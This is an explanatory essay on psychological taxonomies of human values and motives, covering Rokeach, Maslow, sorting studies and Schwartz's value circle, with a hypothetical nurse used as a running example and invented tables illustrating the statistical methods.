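# Taxonomies of human values and their use in defining personal success

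## What values, needs and goals are

A taxonomy of human values sorts what people want from life into categories and states how those categories are related. Some taxonomies are plain lists. Others are hierarchies, in which one category comes before the next, or circles, in which neighbouring categories are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Psychologists and sociologists build them to compare people and cultures, to explain choices, and sometimes to judge whether a person is thriving. The categories tend to have familiar names, such as status, freedom, joy and security, but different authors use these names for different kinds of thing. Security, for example, is a need that every human being has according to one author, and an ideal that matters a lot to some people and little to others according to another.

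Maya, a hypothetical nurse, is deciding whether to leave her salaried hospital job and open her own practice. She cares about status (being admired by colleagues and patients), freedom (setting her own hours and methods), joy (liking her working days) and security (knowing the rent is covered). Whether the practice would improve her life depends partly on what kind of thing each of these is.

### Value, motive, goal, need, preference

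A *value* is a broad, desirable goal that holds across situations and guides a person's choices and judgements. This definition closely follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), who adds in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* that values vary in importance. In everyday speech, "value" can also mean the rating someone gives a thing, a use that Williams and Albert distinguish from the first in *Values*. For example, someone who says that industrial countries place a high value on schooling is reporting a rating. The standard behind that rating becomes clear when someone calls schooling good because it makes an economy efficient. Taxonomies of values classify these standards.

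A *motive* is something a person wants that drives their behaviour, whether or not they would call it a value. A *goal* is an end state a person pursues, from finishing a form to raising a family. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, as *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges, but a goal can lack any drive of its own. Crossing a room, for example, can be a goal merely because it is a step in a longer plan, whereas wanting water when thirsty drives behaviour directly.

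A *psychological need* is a condition that, according to some theory, people require to thrive, whether or not they value it. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, name three (competence, autonomy and relatedness) and treat them as necessary for psychological growth, integrity and well-being. A *preference* is a liking for one thing over another, and it can be about anything. Schwartz gives security and independence as examples of values, and says that thirst and a preference for blue ties are not values.

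One person's bad month can show how needs, goals, motives, preferences and values differ. Maya has worked a long run of nights on a hospital ward. She needs rest but doesn't value it; she thinks of resting as slacking and admires the colleagues who never sit down. Psychological needs can go unvalued in the same way. She has stopped seeing her friends and thinks little of it, but she is getting low. She has also applied for promotion to ward manager. The promotion is a goal, and she doesn't want it for itself, since the paperwork bores her. She wants the standing it would give her with the doctors, and she is driven by an old rivalry with a classmate who got there first. The rivalry is a motive, and she would be embarrassed to hear anyone call it a value. Her liking for the desk by the window is a preference. Freedom is one of her values. It makes her wary of the manager's rota, and it also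 affects how she votes and how she is bringing up her daughter.

Pincus (2024) rejects the distinction between values and needs. In *Values as Motives*, he reviews the leading definitions of values and concludes that they all reduce to emotional needs, of which he counts twelve. In his view, needs range from the body's chemistry to social recognition and a purpose in life, and "value" is another word for the higher ones. He cites Schwartz in support, because Schwartz describes values as the way people represent the requirements of the body, of social interaction and of group survival. But people can have needs they don't represent. If Maya's picture of the good life leaves out company, she still needs it, and someone assessing her life would then want separate words for needs and values. Pincus's position is stronger if he claims only that many answers on a values survey express underlying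 needs.

### What most theorists agree on

Theorists agree more about what makes something a value than about which values there are. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* collects five features from several decades of other people's theories. Values are beliefs tied to emotion. Maya, who values independence, gets angry when a manager overrules her about a patient. Values also refer to desirable goals. They are abstract, which separates them from attitudes and from norms. A norm tells particular people what to do in particular circumstances, such as handing over patients before leaving a shift, and may rest on several values at once. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Finally, people rank values against one another. This ranking gives each person a set of *priorities*, the relative importance they give to different values, so two nurses who both believe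 in freedom and security may still make different decisions about the same job offer.

This description covers the form of values but not their content. Schwartz points out that an almost infinite number of specific values would fit it, so comparing people's values requires a shorter set of categories.

Researchers also disagree about whether a value must be something we *ought* to desire. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value in 1951 as a conception of the desirable that influences which actions and ends people select; the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Values* reprints the definition in full. Williams and Albert interpret "desirable" here as what we ought to desire, and note that this excludes purely hedonic values. Oyserman (2015) takes a similar view in *Values, Psychology of*, writing that values guide choices by evoking basic principles of what is right. On a strict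 reading, Maya's joy would be only a desire, unless she thinks she ought to enjoy her work. Schwartz, however, counts pleasure among his ten basic values. His wider usage seems better for judging one person's success, because excluding joy when Maya feels no duty to be joyful would leave out something she plainly cares about.

### Ends and means: Rokeach's survey

*End values* are things people want for their own sake, and *means values* are things they want as a way to get something else. The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach built a version of this distinction into a survey he published in 1973, and Schwartz's later theory grew out of Rokeach's work.

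The survey contains 36 values in two lists of 18. *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022) prints the lists side by side. The "terminal" values are end states, such as freedom, happiness, pleasure, social recognition, family security, a comfortable life, salvation and a world at peace. The "instrumental" values are ways of behaving, such as honesty, ambition, courage, politeness, cleanliness and obedience. Respondents rank the first list by importance as guiding principles in their lives, then do the same with the second. (A shortened classroom form, the *Rokeach Values Survey*, also calls the terminal values "End Values" and has people tick and rank only their top five.) Rokeach assumed that all people hold the same small number of values, to different degrees. On this view, individuals differ in how they order the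 values, and a list of 18 allows more than six quadrillion orders.

Rokeach had no theory from which to derive his lists of values. According to Schwartz, he gathered values from the literature, interviews with people in Michigan and words for personality traits, then kept the ones that differed most from each other in meaning and correlated least in people's answers. He hoped for a reasonably comprehensive and universal set, but admitted that he could not yet claim to have one.

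Rokeach's instrumental values are also not quite the same as means values. Honesty is a way of behaving, but Maya may be honest with her patients for its own sake. A comfortable life is on the terminal list, yet plenty of people want comfort mainly because it frees them for something else. Rokeach recognised that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another. Schwartz questioned whether researchers should keep the two lists apart. He used importance ratings from 97 samples in 44 countries to map which values people rated similarly, and terminal and instrumental items did not separate. He also cites a 1989 study by Weishut, in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, 16 of which appeared in both noun and adjective forms. The ratings for the two forms were virtually identical.

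That is good evidence against sorting *words* into ends and means. It is much weaker evidence against the distinction itself, because a rating of how important something is doesn't show what the person wants it for. Maya could rate security very highly because she has always hated uncertainty and wants security as an end. Or she could rate it highly only because a steady salary has so far paid for her free weekends. In that case, a practice that gave her the weekends but a less steady income would be a much smaller loss to her than her rating suggests. Someone has to ask her which it is, because neither the word "security" nor its place in her ranking shows her reason.

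### Maslow's grouping by need

Thirty years before Rokeach's survey, the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed what is still the best-known grouping of human wants. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) named five sets of needs: physiological needs such as food and water, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualization, by which he meant becoming everything that one is capable of becoming. He ranked them by what he called prepotency, meaning that a person who lacks both food and respect will want food more. Once food is no longer a worry, it stops organising the person's behaviour and the next set of needs takes over, and so on up the hierarchy.

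The order of needs in Maslow's original paper is less strict than its reputation suggests. He thought a need could appear before the previous one was fully met. He illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who might be 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 in safety, 50 in love, 40 in esteem and 10 in self-actualization. He also listed exceptions to the order: creative people who create despite what they lack, people who want only enough to eat after long unemployment, and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal.

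Maslow's most common exception to his order of needs is people who seem to put esteem before love. He argues that they are seeking love and assert themselves to get it, because they believe a strong and confident person is more likely to be loved. This may well be true of many people, but if a theorist can explain away any reversal of the order like this, it becomes hard to say what observation would count against the order. Asking people about their motives doesn't settle the matter either, because Maslow thought that the basic needs are more often unconscious than conscious.

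Maslow acknowledged that his theory came mostly from clinical experience, and he offered it as a "suggested program or framework for future research". According to an Illinois State University teaching page, the theory has had great influence but has very limited empirical support.

Rokeach grouped things a person believes in, while Maslow grouped things a person lacks, so they classify Maya's concerns differently. Rokeach lists freedom and social recognition separately, and Maya could rank one first and the other last. Maslow puts the desire for independence and freedom under esteem, together with the desire for prestige. That grouping is consistent even if Maya feels that the two desires conflict, because it only requires that both be things a person can lack.

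### Three tasks for a taxonomy

A set of categories like these can be used to describe what people want, predict what they will do, or say what is good for them. A taxonomy can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others, because each is tested differently.

A taxonomy that describes what people want fails if people want things that fit none of its categories, or if it splits what people treat as one thing. Its main benefit is that it makes people and studies easier to compare. Talevich and colleagues note that researchers often let participants write down goals in their own words, which makes such comparisons difficult.

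Using categories to predict people's choices is more demanding. Rokeach wanted his values to serve this purpose, and regarded them as determinants of social behaviour as well as guides to it. Maslow did not quite intend his needs to predict choices. He claimed that a person deprived of two things will *want* the more basic one, but need not act on that want, because behaviour has many other causes. If a critic cites the hunger striker as a counterexample, Maslow can therefore reply that he was describing desires, not predicting actions. Later disputes about values are often similar, with each side right about a different task.

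The third task is to say what is good for people, and the test is whether people who get it are better off. Deci and Ryan's needs belong here, because if relatedness is necessary for well-being, a person who lacks it will suffer even if she ranks it last on every survey. A theorist also has to say what "better off" means, which philosophers dispute. Theorists can easily take on this task without saying so. When Maslow writes "What a man can be, he must be", he could be reporting a restlessness he had observed in people or recommending a way to live.

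For Maya, the three tasks are separate questions of increasing difficulty. Describing what she wants is easy, because she can name her four concerns herself. Predicting whether she will resign requires knowing her priorities and much else, including her savings and the local rules on nurse-led practices. Deciding whether she *should* resign is harder still. Her own practice might give her the freedom she values but leave her alone in a consulting room all day, without the company she needs and did not think to list.

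## How researchers sort motives into categories

Researchers can derive a short set of categories for motives from a theory of what humans have to do to survive and live together. They can instead ask many people how important each motive is to them, and group the motives whose ratings rise and fall together. Or they can ask people which motives resemble one another, and group those. Because these methods start from different information, they often produce different categories.

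### A worked example with five motives

Suppose twenty people each receive five cards, with one motive on each, and group the ones they think belong together into piles. This invented table shows how many people put each pair in the same pile.

| | Money | Financial security | Independence | Close friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial security** | 17 | | | |
| **Independence** | 5 | 8 | | |
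| **Close friends** | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Popularity** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

*Cluster analysis* turns a table like this into a tree by joining the most similar items first. Money and financial security merge at 17, and close friends and popularity merge at 15. The researcher then needs a way to measure how similar two groups are. A simple one is to average the counts for every pair made up of one card from each group. Independence averages 6.5 with the two money cards (5 and 8) and 0 with the two social ones, so it joins the money cards. The last merge compares six pairs. Of these, only money and popularity shared a pile, which happened 3 times, so the average is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5.

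```
All five motives (0.5)
├── (6.5)
│   ├── (17)  Money + Financial security
│   └── Independence
└── (15)  Close friends + Popularity
```

The number of categories taken from the tree depends on the researcher's cutoff for merging groups. Rejecting every merge below 10 leaves three groups, while rejecting only those below 1 leaves two.

### Why importance ratings can give different groups

Suppose the same twenty people rate how important each motive is to them, from 1 to 7. Ten are competitive, and give 6 to money and popularity and 3 to everything else. The other ten do the reverse. The correlation between two sets of ratings runs from −1, when they move in perfectly opposite directions, to 1, when they move together perfectly. In this example, the correlation is 1 for money and popularity and −1 for money and financial security. An analysis of these ratings would therefore group money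 with popularity, and financial security with independence and close friends. Although nobody has changed their mind about what the words mean, this grouping splits both pairs that the sorters found most alike.

One person's ratings are even weaker evidence of how similar two values are. Maya might give both independence and financial security a 6. The two are equally important to her but quite different, which is why she finds the decision about her own practice hard.

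Talevich and colleagues base their choice of method on the difference between the importance of motives and their similarity. Drawing on the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Arie Kruglanski, they argue that importance shows how a person divides limited time and effort among motives, while similarity shows how the motives relate in content. They criticise an earlier study in which Wicker and colleagues had people rate how much they wanted each of 56 things, because the analysis failed to group items with similar meanings. This is a fault only if the aim is to map meanings. Ratings are more direct evidence of which goals the same people tend to care about. Schwartz based his value circle on ratings, using multidimensional scaling, which draws the items as points on a map.

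Sorting also has a weakness that Talevich and colleagues don't discuss. They point out that Schwartz's circle places power opposite concern for everyone's welfare, whereas power and morality are unrelated in their own results. But a sorting table counts how often people put two motives in the same pile, and that count can't go below zero. Conflicting motives and unrelated motives both end up in separate piles, so sorting alone can't show that two motives are unrelated rather than opposed.

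In *Navigating Motivation*, Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues (2021) tested whether motives that are close in meaning also occur together in experience. They took seven motives from the literature: consumption, care, affiliation, achievement, power, anger and fear. Participants assigned words to these motives, and the researchers used the results to map which motives were close in meaning. In a second study, participants rated how well the words described what they were feeling at that moment. Motives that were close in meaning were more likely to occur together, and most of the map matched these ratings. This gives some support to grouping motives by similarity in meaning, though a passing feeling is not the same as a lasting priority.

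### From 161 motives to three groups

The largest sorting study grew out of a smaller one. In 2001, Chulef, Read and Walsh published a taxonomy of 135 goals drawn from earlier lists. *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (Hobbs and Gordon, 2010) reports that these lists included 44 personality variables from Henry Murray, Rokeach's 36 values and Wicker's 56 goals. Participants sorted 135 index cards, usually on the floor of an empty room because no table was big enough.

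Read and Walsh later joined Talevich and two others to redo the work, and in their joint paper they acknowledged problems with the first version. The sample was small and narrow, the tree had no defined levels, and some clusters contained only two goals. Nearly all the goals were things to approach, such as friendship, rather than things to avoid, such as rejection. To find missing motives, the team used their earlier study, in which people read descriptions of individuals with various personality traits and listed the motives they expected each to have. That study added motives such as being on time, showing empathy and avoiding effort. These and some additions from recent theories brought the list to 161 motives.

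Participants sorted 161 motives by dragging them on a screen into as many groups as they needed, though the instructions recommended no more than 30. They were asked to set their own values aside and sort by "common themes, or topics". Sorting took around 45 minutes, whereas comparing every pair of motives would have taken each person 12,880 judgements, or about eleven hours at three seconds a judgement. Of the 489 people who sorted the full list, 235 came from a university subject pool, 125 from a psychology research website, 126 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online jobs) and three from online advertisements. They were 18 to 70 years old, 330 were women, and all lived in the United States.

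The team counted how often each pair of motives shared a group and analysed the counts with Ward's method, which at each step merges the two clusters that add least to the variation within clusters when combined. The resulting tree had three clusters at the top, which the team called Meaning, Communion and Agency, and nine clusters below them.

| Broadest group | Cluster | Some of its motives |
|---|---|---|
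| Meaning | Morality & Virtue | being honest, helping others, being respected |
| | Religion & Spirituality | pleasing God, growing spiritually |
| | Self-Actualization | knowing myself, being happy, being creative |
| Communion | Avoidance | avoiding stress, rejection or effort |
| | Social Relating | having close friends, feeling safe, controlling others |
| | Health | being physically fit |
| | Family | being a good parent, respecting elders |
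| Agency | Mastery & Competence | being independent, getting an education |
| | Financial & Occupational Success | lifetime financial security, having work I like |

The full tree has five levels, with 3, 9, 14, 25 and 44 clusters. Being independent, for instance, belongs to Confidence & Autonomy at the most detailed level, then to the progressively broader clusters of Self-Efficacy, Ambition & Ability, Mastery & Competence, and Agency. Researchers can choose the level that suits their question.

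Many psychologists had already distinguished agency (achieving things as an individual) from communion (connecting with others). Talevich and colleagues present Meaning as their new finding, a third group as broad as the other two. Some of the placements are odd. They expected power to come under Agency, but the sorters put it with friendship and intimacy. Their explanation is that power, like friendship, concerns other people, whereas most of the Agency motives concern only oneself. That is plausible, and it shows that this kind of tree groups motives by topic, even when they are very different things to want, such as getting revenge and making friends. Helping others fell under Meaning, although the team thought it could equally belong in Communion.

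The categories can help predict people's plans when combined with importance ratings. Researchers ask people how important each motive is and how far a particular choice would help or hinder it, then combine the answers into a "Goal Impact" score. Brougham and Walsh did this with older adults, using the 2001 taxonomy. The scores explained an extra 20 per cent of the variation in plans to retire, beyond what age, health and wealth explained, bringing the total to 46 per cent. These results are for plans, which people don't always carry out. Larger and smaller sets of motives predicted the plans about equally well, so the exact number of categories didn't matter much, at least for this purpose.

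### Two other constructions

The psychologists Martin Ford and C. W. Nichols listed 24 types of goal without arranging them in a hierarchy. In *Taxonomy of human goals and some possible applications*, they drew their initial categories from research on achievement, personality and social motivation, and describe the result as "simply a long list". Hobbs and Gordon note that the goals range from states within the person, such as happiness, to relations between the person and the environment, such as material gain.

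In *APG Personal Application Guide*, Ford (2013) prints the list on a worksheet where people write down their current goals. It works well as a prompt, and Maya could use it to notice a goal she had left out. Each type of goal includes both something to seek and something to avoid. "Self-determination", for example, means being free to make choices and also avoiding pressure or coercion, and Ford treats winning approval and avoiding rejection as a single type. Talevich and colleagues' sorters mostly separated what people seek from what they avoid. They put avoiding rejection in a cluster with avoiding criticism, away from being popular or respected. Both arrangements are reasonable. Someone helping Maya set goals may want winning approval and avoiding rejection together, while someone studying anxiety would probably want them apart.

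Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, derived fifteen motives from evolutionary theory. They reasoned that the human way of life poses a limited number of recurring problems, such as finding food, keeping a partner and avoiding infection, and that people evolved a separate motive for each. Hunger, Comfort, Fear and Disgust concern the body, while Lust, Love, Nurture and Attract (wanting to draw sexual interest) concern reproduction. Status, Justice and Affiliate concern living in a group, Create and Hoard concern a person's physical surroundings, and Play and Curiosity concern skills and knowledge.

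To test the list, they wrote ten statements for each motive and asked 510 people in the United Kingdom, matched to the census by age, sex and region, how far they agreed. A typical statement for Status was "Holding a well-respected position in society is important to me". They then used *confirmatory factor analysis*, which checks whether answers vary together in the pattern a theory predicts. They concluded that fourteen of the fifteen motives were real and distinct. The exception was Comfort, possibly because heat, noise and pain each trigger a separate reflex and share no common motive.

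The evidence for the fourteen is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers' standard for a good model was a comparative fit index of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fifteen-motive model scored 0.317 and the fourteen-motive model 0.736. When they kept only the three best statements for each motive, the score rose to 0.866, still below the standard, although this version passed their other test of fit. In an earlier round with a different sample, Hoard, Disgust, Comfort and Play had not appeared as distinct factors, and the team wrote new statements for the motives that lacked enough good ones. That is normal when developing a questionnaire, but it made the later results more likely to match the theory.

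Some of the fourteen also overlap heavily. Curiosity and Play correlate at 0.87, and Attract and Status at 0.82, so another researcher could reasonably merge either pair. The main Create statements, such as liking to come up with inventions, have negative loadings on the Create factor, so a high score on it seems to mean less interest in making things. If so, the correlation of −0.78 between Curiosity and Create means that curious people also like to make things, although Aunger and colleagues interpret it as rivalry between the two motives.

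### How many categories are there?

The number of categories depends first on which motives the researchers include. Talevich and colleagues' list is probably the longest anyone has sorted, but its only reference to eating or drinking is a mention of nutritious food under health. Their tree therefore has no category for hunger, and no analysis of their data could have produced one. Aunger and colleagues include Hunger but have no category for freedom, because they define motives as evolved mechanisms with fairly quick rewards and regard autonomy as a consciously planned objective. Maya's wish to set her own hours isn't a motive under their definition, however strongly she feels it.

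Researchers who share a theory also disagree on the number of motives. Aunger and colleagues find considerable differences between their list and three others that used evolutionary reasoning. Only theirs includes Hoard and Create. Kenrick and colleagues, who set out to update Maslow's hierarchy, have no category for curiosity or justice. Bernard and colleagues include aggression and meaning.

Language and sample also affect the results of sorting. Sorters work with words, and Aunger and colleagues doubt that English words match psychological categories precisely, or that people put every kind of motivation into words. Many psychologists believe some motives are unconscious. *Assessing 16 Fundamental Motives With Fewer Than 50 Items* describes these as preferences people cannot report, which researchers try to measure indirectly, for example through the stories people tell about pictures.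 A sorting task would miss these motives. Talevich and colleagues' sorters all lived in one country, and the team says the task is too long and complicated to repeat easily elsewhere. Importance ratings are much quicker to collect, and Grouzet and colleagues gathered them for 57 goals in 15 cultures.

Finally, researchers have to decide where to cut the tree. The three senior members of Talevich's team settled on 44 detailed clusters after "a fair amount of discussion and debate". For the middle levels, they drew lines across the diagram at even intervals and tried different numbers of lines until the groups made sense to them. This is a reasonable way to make a useful tool, but the number of categories depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

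Personality researchers are much closer to agreement than motive researchers, whose lists above range from three groups to 44. Most accept that five broad traits, the *Big Five*, summarise how people differ: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. However, *Construct and criterion validity of the HEXACO Medium School Inventory Extended (MSI-E)* reports that studies in Dutch, Korean, Polish and several other languages have tended to find six.

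Trait researchers probably settled on the Big Five partly because most of them used the same method. They took the adjectives that a language has for describing people, had participants rate themselves or others on them, and looked for the factors behind the ratings. Motive researchers have varied the starting list, the question and the analysis all at once, so when two taxonomies differ it is hard to know why. *Lexical derivation of the PINT taxonomy of goals* (2020) applied the trait researchers' method to goals. The team found 1,060 English words for goals and had 1,026 people rate how committed they were to approaching or avoiding them. The same four groups appeared in both of the first two studies: Prominence, Inclusiveness, Negativity Prevention and Tradition. The first two sound like agency and communion. Tradition is a main group here, but in Talevich and colleagues' tree, being conventional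 or traditional is a single motive inside a cluster about stability. Both studies came from one project and used English words. If other teams keep finding the same four groups in other languages, motives may get their own version of the Big Five.

Until then, the right number of categories depends on the decision at hand. Sorting motives into three groups puts Maya's wish for independence and her wish for financial security together under Agency, which hides the conflict she is trying to resolve. The two wishes are in separate clusters when there are nine, so she can at least ask how much of one she would give up for the other.

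## Schwartz's circle of ten and nineteen values

Shalom Schwartz built his circle of values around the conflicts between them. Maya, for example, wants both freedom and security, but having more of one tends to leave her with less of the other. A tree of categories can put these values on separate branches, but it can't show that conflict. Researchers use Schwartz's model more than any other taxonomy of values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality research, counted 34 articles that relied on it and no more than 13 for any other approach to values.

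### Three requirements and ten values

Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the need for groups to survive and look after their members. *Conformity*, for example, comes from the demands of coordination and group survival, because people can't work together smoothly if they act on every impulse, and a group whose members keep hurting each other may not last. *Self-direction* comes from people's biological need for mastery and from the autonomy and independence that dealing with others requires.

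| Value | Its defining goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards, shown through competence |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that would upset others or break social rules |
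| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

Some of these values differ only slightly. Achievement and power both concern social esteem, but people who value achievement seek it by performing well, while people who value power seek it by holding a high position. A nurse who wants her colleagues to see how well she runs a clinic values achievement, while one who wants them to need her permission values power. Benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate, but a benevolent person helps because she cares and a conforming one helps to avoid trouble.

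The derivation is fairly loose. It gives a plausible reason for each value, but another theorist could start from the same three requirements and arrive at eight values or fifteen. The case for Schwartz's list therefore depends mostly on how well people's answers fit it.

### Why neighbours agree and opposites conflict

Schwartz's main claim is that acting on one value has consequences for others. Defying a manager, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Working for one's own success fits well with seeking power but can get in the way of helping others. Together, these agreements and conflicts arrange the values in a circle, shown here in simplified form.

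```
 SELF-TRANSCENDENCE        |        OPENNESS TO CHANGE
            Universalism   |   Self-direction
         Benevolence       |        Stimulation
                           |
---------------------------+--------------- Hedonism --
                           |
 Conformity, Tradition     |        Achievement
              Security     |   Power
 CONSERVATION              |          SELF-ENHANCEMENT
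```

Two axes run diagonally across the drawing. One sets *self-enhancement* (pursuing one's own interests) against *self-transcendence* (concern for the interests of others). The other sets *openness to change* (independence and new experience) against *conservation* (order, self-restraint and keeping things as they are). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement, so it sits on the border between them. Values in the right half of the circle mainly concern the person who holds them, while those in the left half concern other people and institutions. Values in the top half relate to growth, and those in the bottom half to protecting oneself from threats.

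Opening a practice would serve Maya's self-direction and probably some wish for stimulation, at the expense of security. The circle fits her dilemma well because it places self-direction and security, the two values she finds hardest to reconcile, on opposite sides.

Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel. The motives blend into one another, so the borders between values are partly a matter of convenience. A researcher can divide the same circle into four broad values, ten narrower ones or nineteen that are narrower still.

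### How ratings become a map

Schwartz and others test the circle with *multidimensional scaling*, a method that turns correlations into distances. They ask many people how important each value is to them, or how much they resemble someone who holds it, and correlate the answers. A computer then places the values on a flat map so that pairs with high correlations are close together and pairs with low ones are far apart.

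A small invented example shows why the result can be a circle. Suppose four values have these correlations.

| | Stimulation | Power | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | 0.1 | | |
| **Tradition** | −0.5 | 0.1 | |
| **Universalism** | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

A straight line cannot represent the correlations in this table. If the values are placed in the order power, stimulation, universalism, tradition, each pair of neighbors correlates at 0.1, but power and tradition, which also correlate at 0.1, are furthest apart. Bending the line until its ends meet solves this by putting the four values at the corners of a square, with the pairs that correlate at 0.1 along the sides and the pairs that correlate at −0.5 across the longer diagonals.

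Real data never fit perfectly, so the computer moves the points to minimize *stress*, the mismatch between correlations and distances. Each point on the map is usually one question, and the researchers draw borders around the questions meant to measure the same value. They allow the borders to bend, which makes it easier to fit the data to the theory. But if a value's questions were scattered across the map, the theory would still clearly fail for that value.

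Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations support the structure. People differed a lot in which values they put first, but the pattern of neighbours and opposites was much the same.

### One rise and one fall around the circle

Unlike a plain list, the circle also lets researchers predict how all ten values will correlate with something outside the theory, such as how people vote. The correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value with the highest correlation to the value with the lowest. Schwartz gives the example of voting for left-wing parties. If this correlates most with universalism and least with security, the correlations should fall step by step from universalism through benevolence, tradition and conformity to security, and also fall along the other side of the circle.

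He illustrates the approach with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said how much they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. He expected people who valued conformity and tradition to agree least, and both values did correlate negatively with agreement. Hedonism and universalism correlated positively. Self-direction and stimulation lie between those two on the circle, so they should also correlate positively, and a researcher who found otherwise would need to explain why.

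Schwartz welcomes such exceptions as signs of special circumstances. In Israel, for example, relations between Jews, Muslims and Christians changed the link between people's values and their readiness for contact with other groups. Interpreting exceptions this way is reasonable when someone can check the circumstances separately. Otherwise the prediction has the same weakness as Maslow's order of needs.

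### From ten values to nineteen

Twenty years after Schwartz first presented the theory, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle into narrower values. One reason was that Schwartz had chosen varied questions to cover each broad value, and people's answers to varied questions don't always correlate. Another was that a broad value can hide which part of it matters. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany had measured concern for one's own safety separately from concern for the stability of society, and only the second predicted whether people thought immigration had bad consequences.

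The team divided six of the ten values. Self-direction became freedom of thought and freedom of action, and security became personal and societal. Power split into dominance over people and control of resources. Conformity split into following rules and avoiding upsetting people. Benevolence split into caring for the people close to you and being someone they can depend on, and universalism split into justice for all, protecting nature and tolerance. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition each remained a single value.

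Two values were new. *Face* means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation. It lies between power and security, because prestige helps people control others and losing it feels like a threat. *Humility* means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, and it lies between conformity and concern for others. The team found it by noticing that some of the old questions about tradition concerned modesty and accepting one's lot, which the definition of tradition did not mention.

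To test the new version, the team gave 57 questions, three for each value, to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. About two thirds were university students. The researchers first used confirmatory factor analysis, the method that Aunger and colleagues applied to their fifteen motives. The comparative fit index was 0.869 for samples that used one answer scale and 0.843 for those that used another, just under the usual standard of 0.9. The team then dropped nine questions and moved another to a neighbouring value, which raised the scores to 0.915 and 0.892. Such adjustments inflate the scores, as they did for Aunger and colleagues, but even the unadjusted scores were far higher than the first ones Aunger's team got.

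Scaling gave similar support. In 80 per cent of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region on the map. The one clear error in the predicted order was that the team had put universalism next to self-direction, with benevolence further round towards conformity, and the two were reversed in all 15 samples. The computer had started from the theoretical circle, so a critic might suspect that the map would simply reproduce the theory. The reversal makes the rest of the map more credible because it shows that the answers could override the starting positions. The team also got very similar maps when it started from positions calculated from the data.

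### Evidence from 49 cultural groups

In the largest test so far, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) collected answers from 53,472 people using 32 language versions of a revised questionnaire. Most of the groups were convenience samples that local researchers had recruited for their own studies.

They first checked reliability, meaning how well a person's answers to the three questions about a value agree. Fifteen of the 19 values passed a fairly lenient threshold in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Of the other four, freedom of thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in four. All four of the large slices were reliable in every group. A researcher can therefore measure conservation as a whole much better than personal security, the part of it that matters most to someone like Maya,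 who is worried about the rent.

Next, Schwartz and Cieciuch checked whether people in each group distinguished between neighbouring values, analysing each quarter of the circle separately. The self-transcendence values did very well, and the openness and conservation values fitted in more than 80 per cent of groups on every measure. The self-enhancement values did much worse. On the strictest measure, people clearly distinguished achievement, dominance and resources in only 22 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch got an acceptable fit in every group by adjusting the model for each one, but that's weak evidence because they chose the adjustments after seeing where the model failed.

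The problems were worse in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is precarious, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. People there may gain money, rank and success together.

Averaged over all 49 groups, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. However, Schwartz had changed the prediction since 2012 by moving benevolence next to self-direction, where it had appeared in the earlier samples. The 2021 result is still a proper test of the new order because it comes from new and far more varied data. But Schwartz derived that order partly from people's answers, not only from the three requirements.

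Individual groups also closely resembled the average map. All 49 matched it along the axis from social to personal values, and 40 matched it along the axis from growth to protection. The clear exceptions were Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. The match was again better in more developed societies, so "universal" is slightly too strong a word for the circle.

In a single-country study, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the revised questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. They report that it measured the 19 values and the four large slices consistently. Their sample is larger and more varied in age than the Chinese group in the 2021 study, which had 1,201 people with an average age of 24.

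#### What researchers can compare between cultures

Schwartz and Cieciuch found that, for most of the values, the questions related to the underlying value in much the same way in every group. Researchers can therefore ask, for example, whether valuing tradition goes with religious attendance in both Poland and Japan, but they can't use the scores to say that Poles value tradition more than the Japanese do.

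Suppose, for example, that a sentence about following rules sounds milder in one language than in another, and everyone who reads the milder version agrees half a point more. Within each country, the people who care most about rules still give the highest answers, and any correlation with age or voting is unaffected. But the country with the milder sentence has a higher average, even if people in both countries care about rules equally.

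Schwartz and Cieciuch think researchers can also compare how different cultures rank the values. This seems a little generous, because the same half point would also push rules up the ranking in one country. It matters less at the extremes, where a small difference in wording wouldn't reverse the values' positions. Caring for people close to one typically scored about 0.8 above a group's average for all values, and dominance about 1.4 below it.

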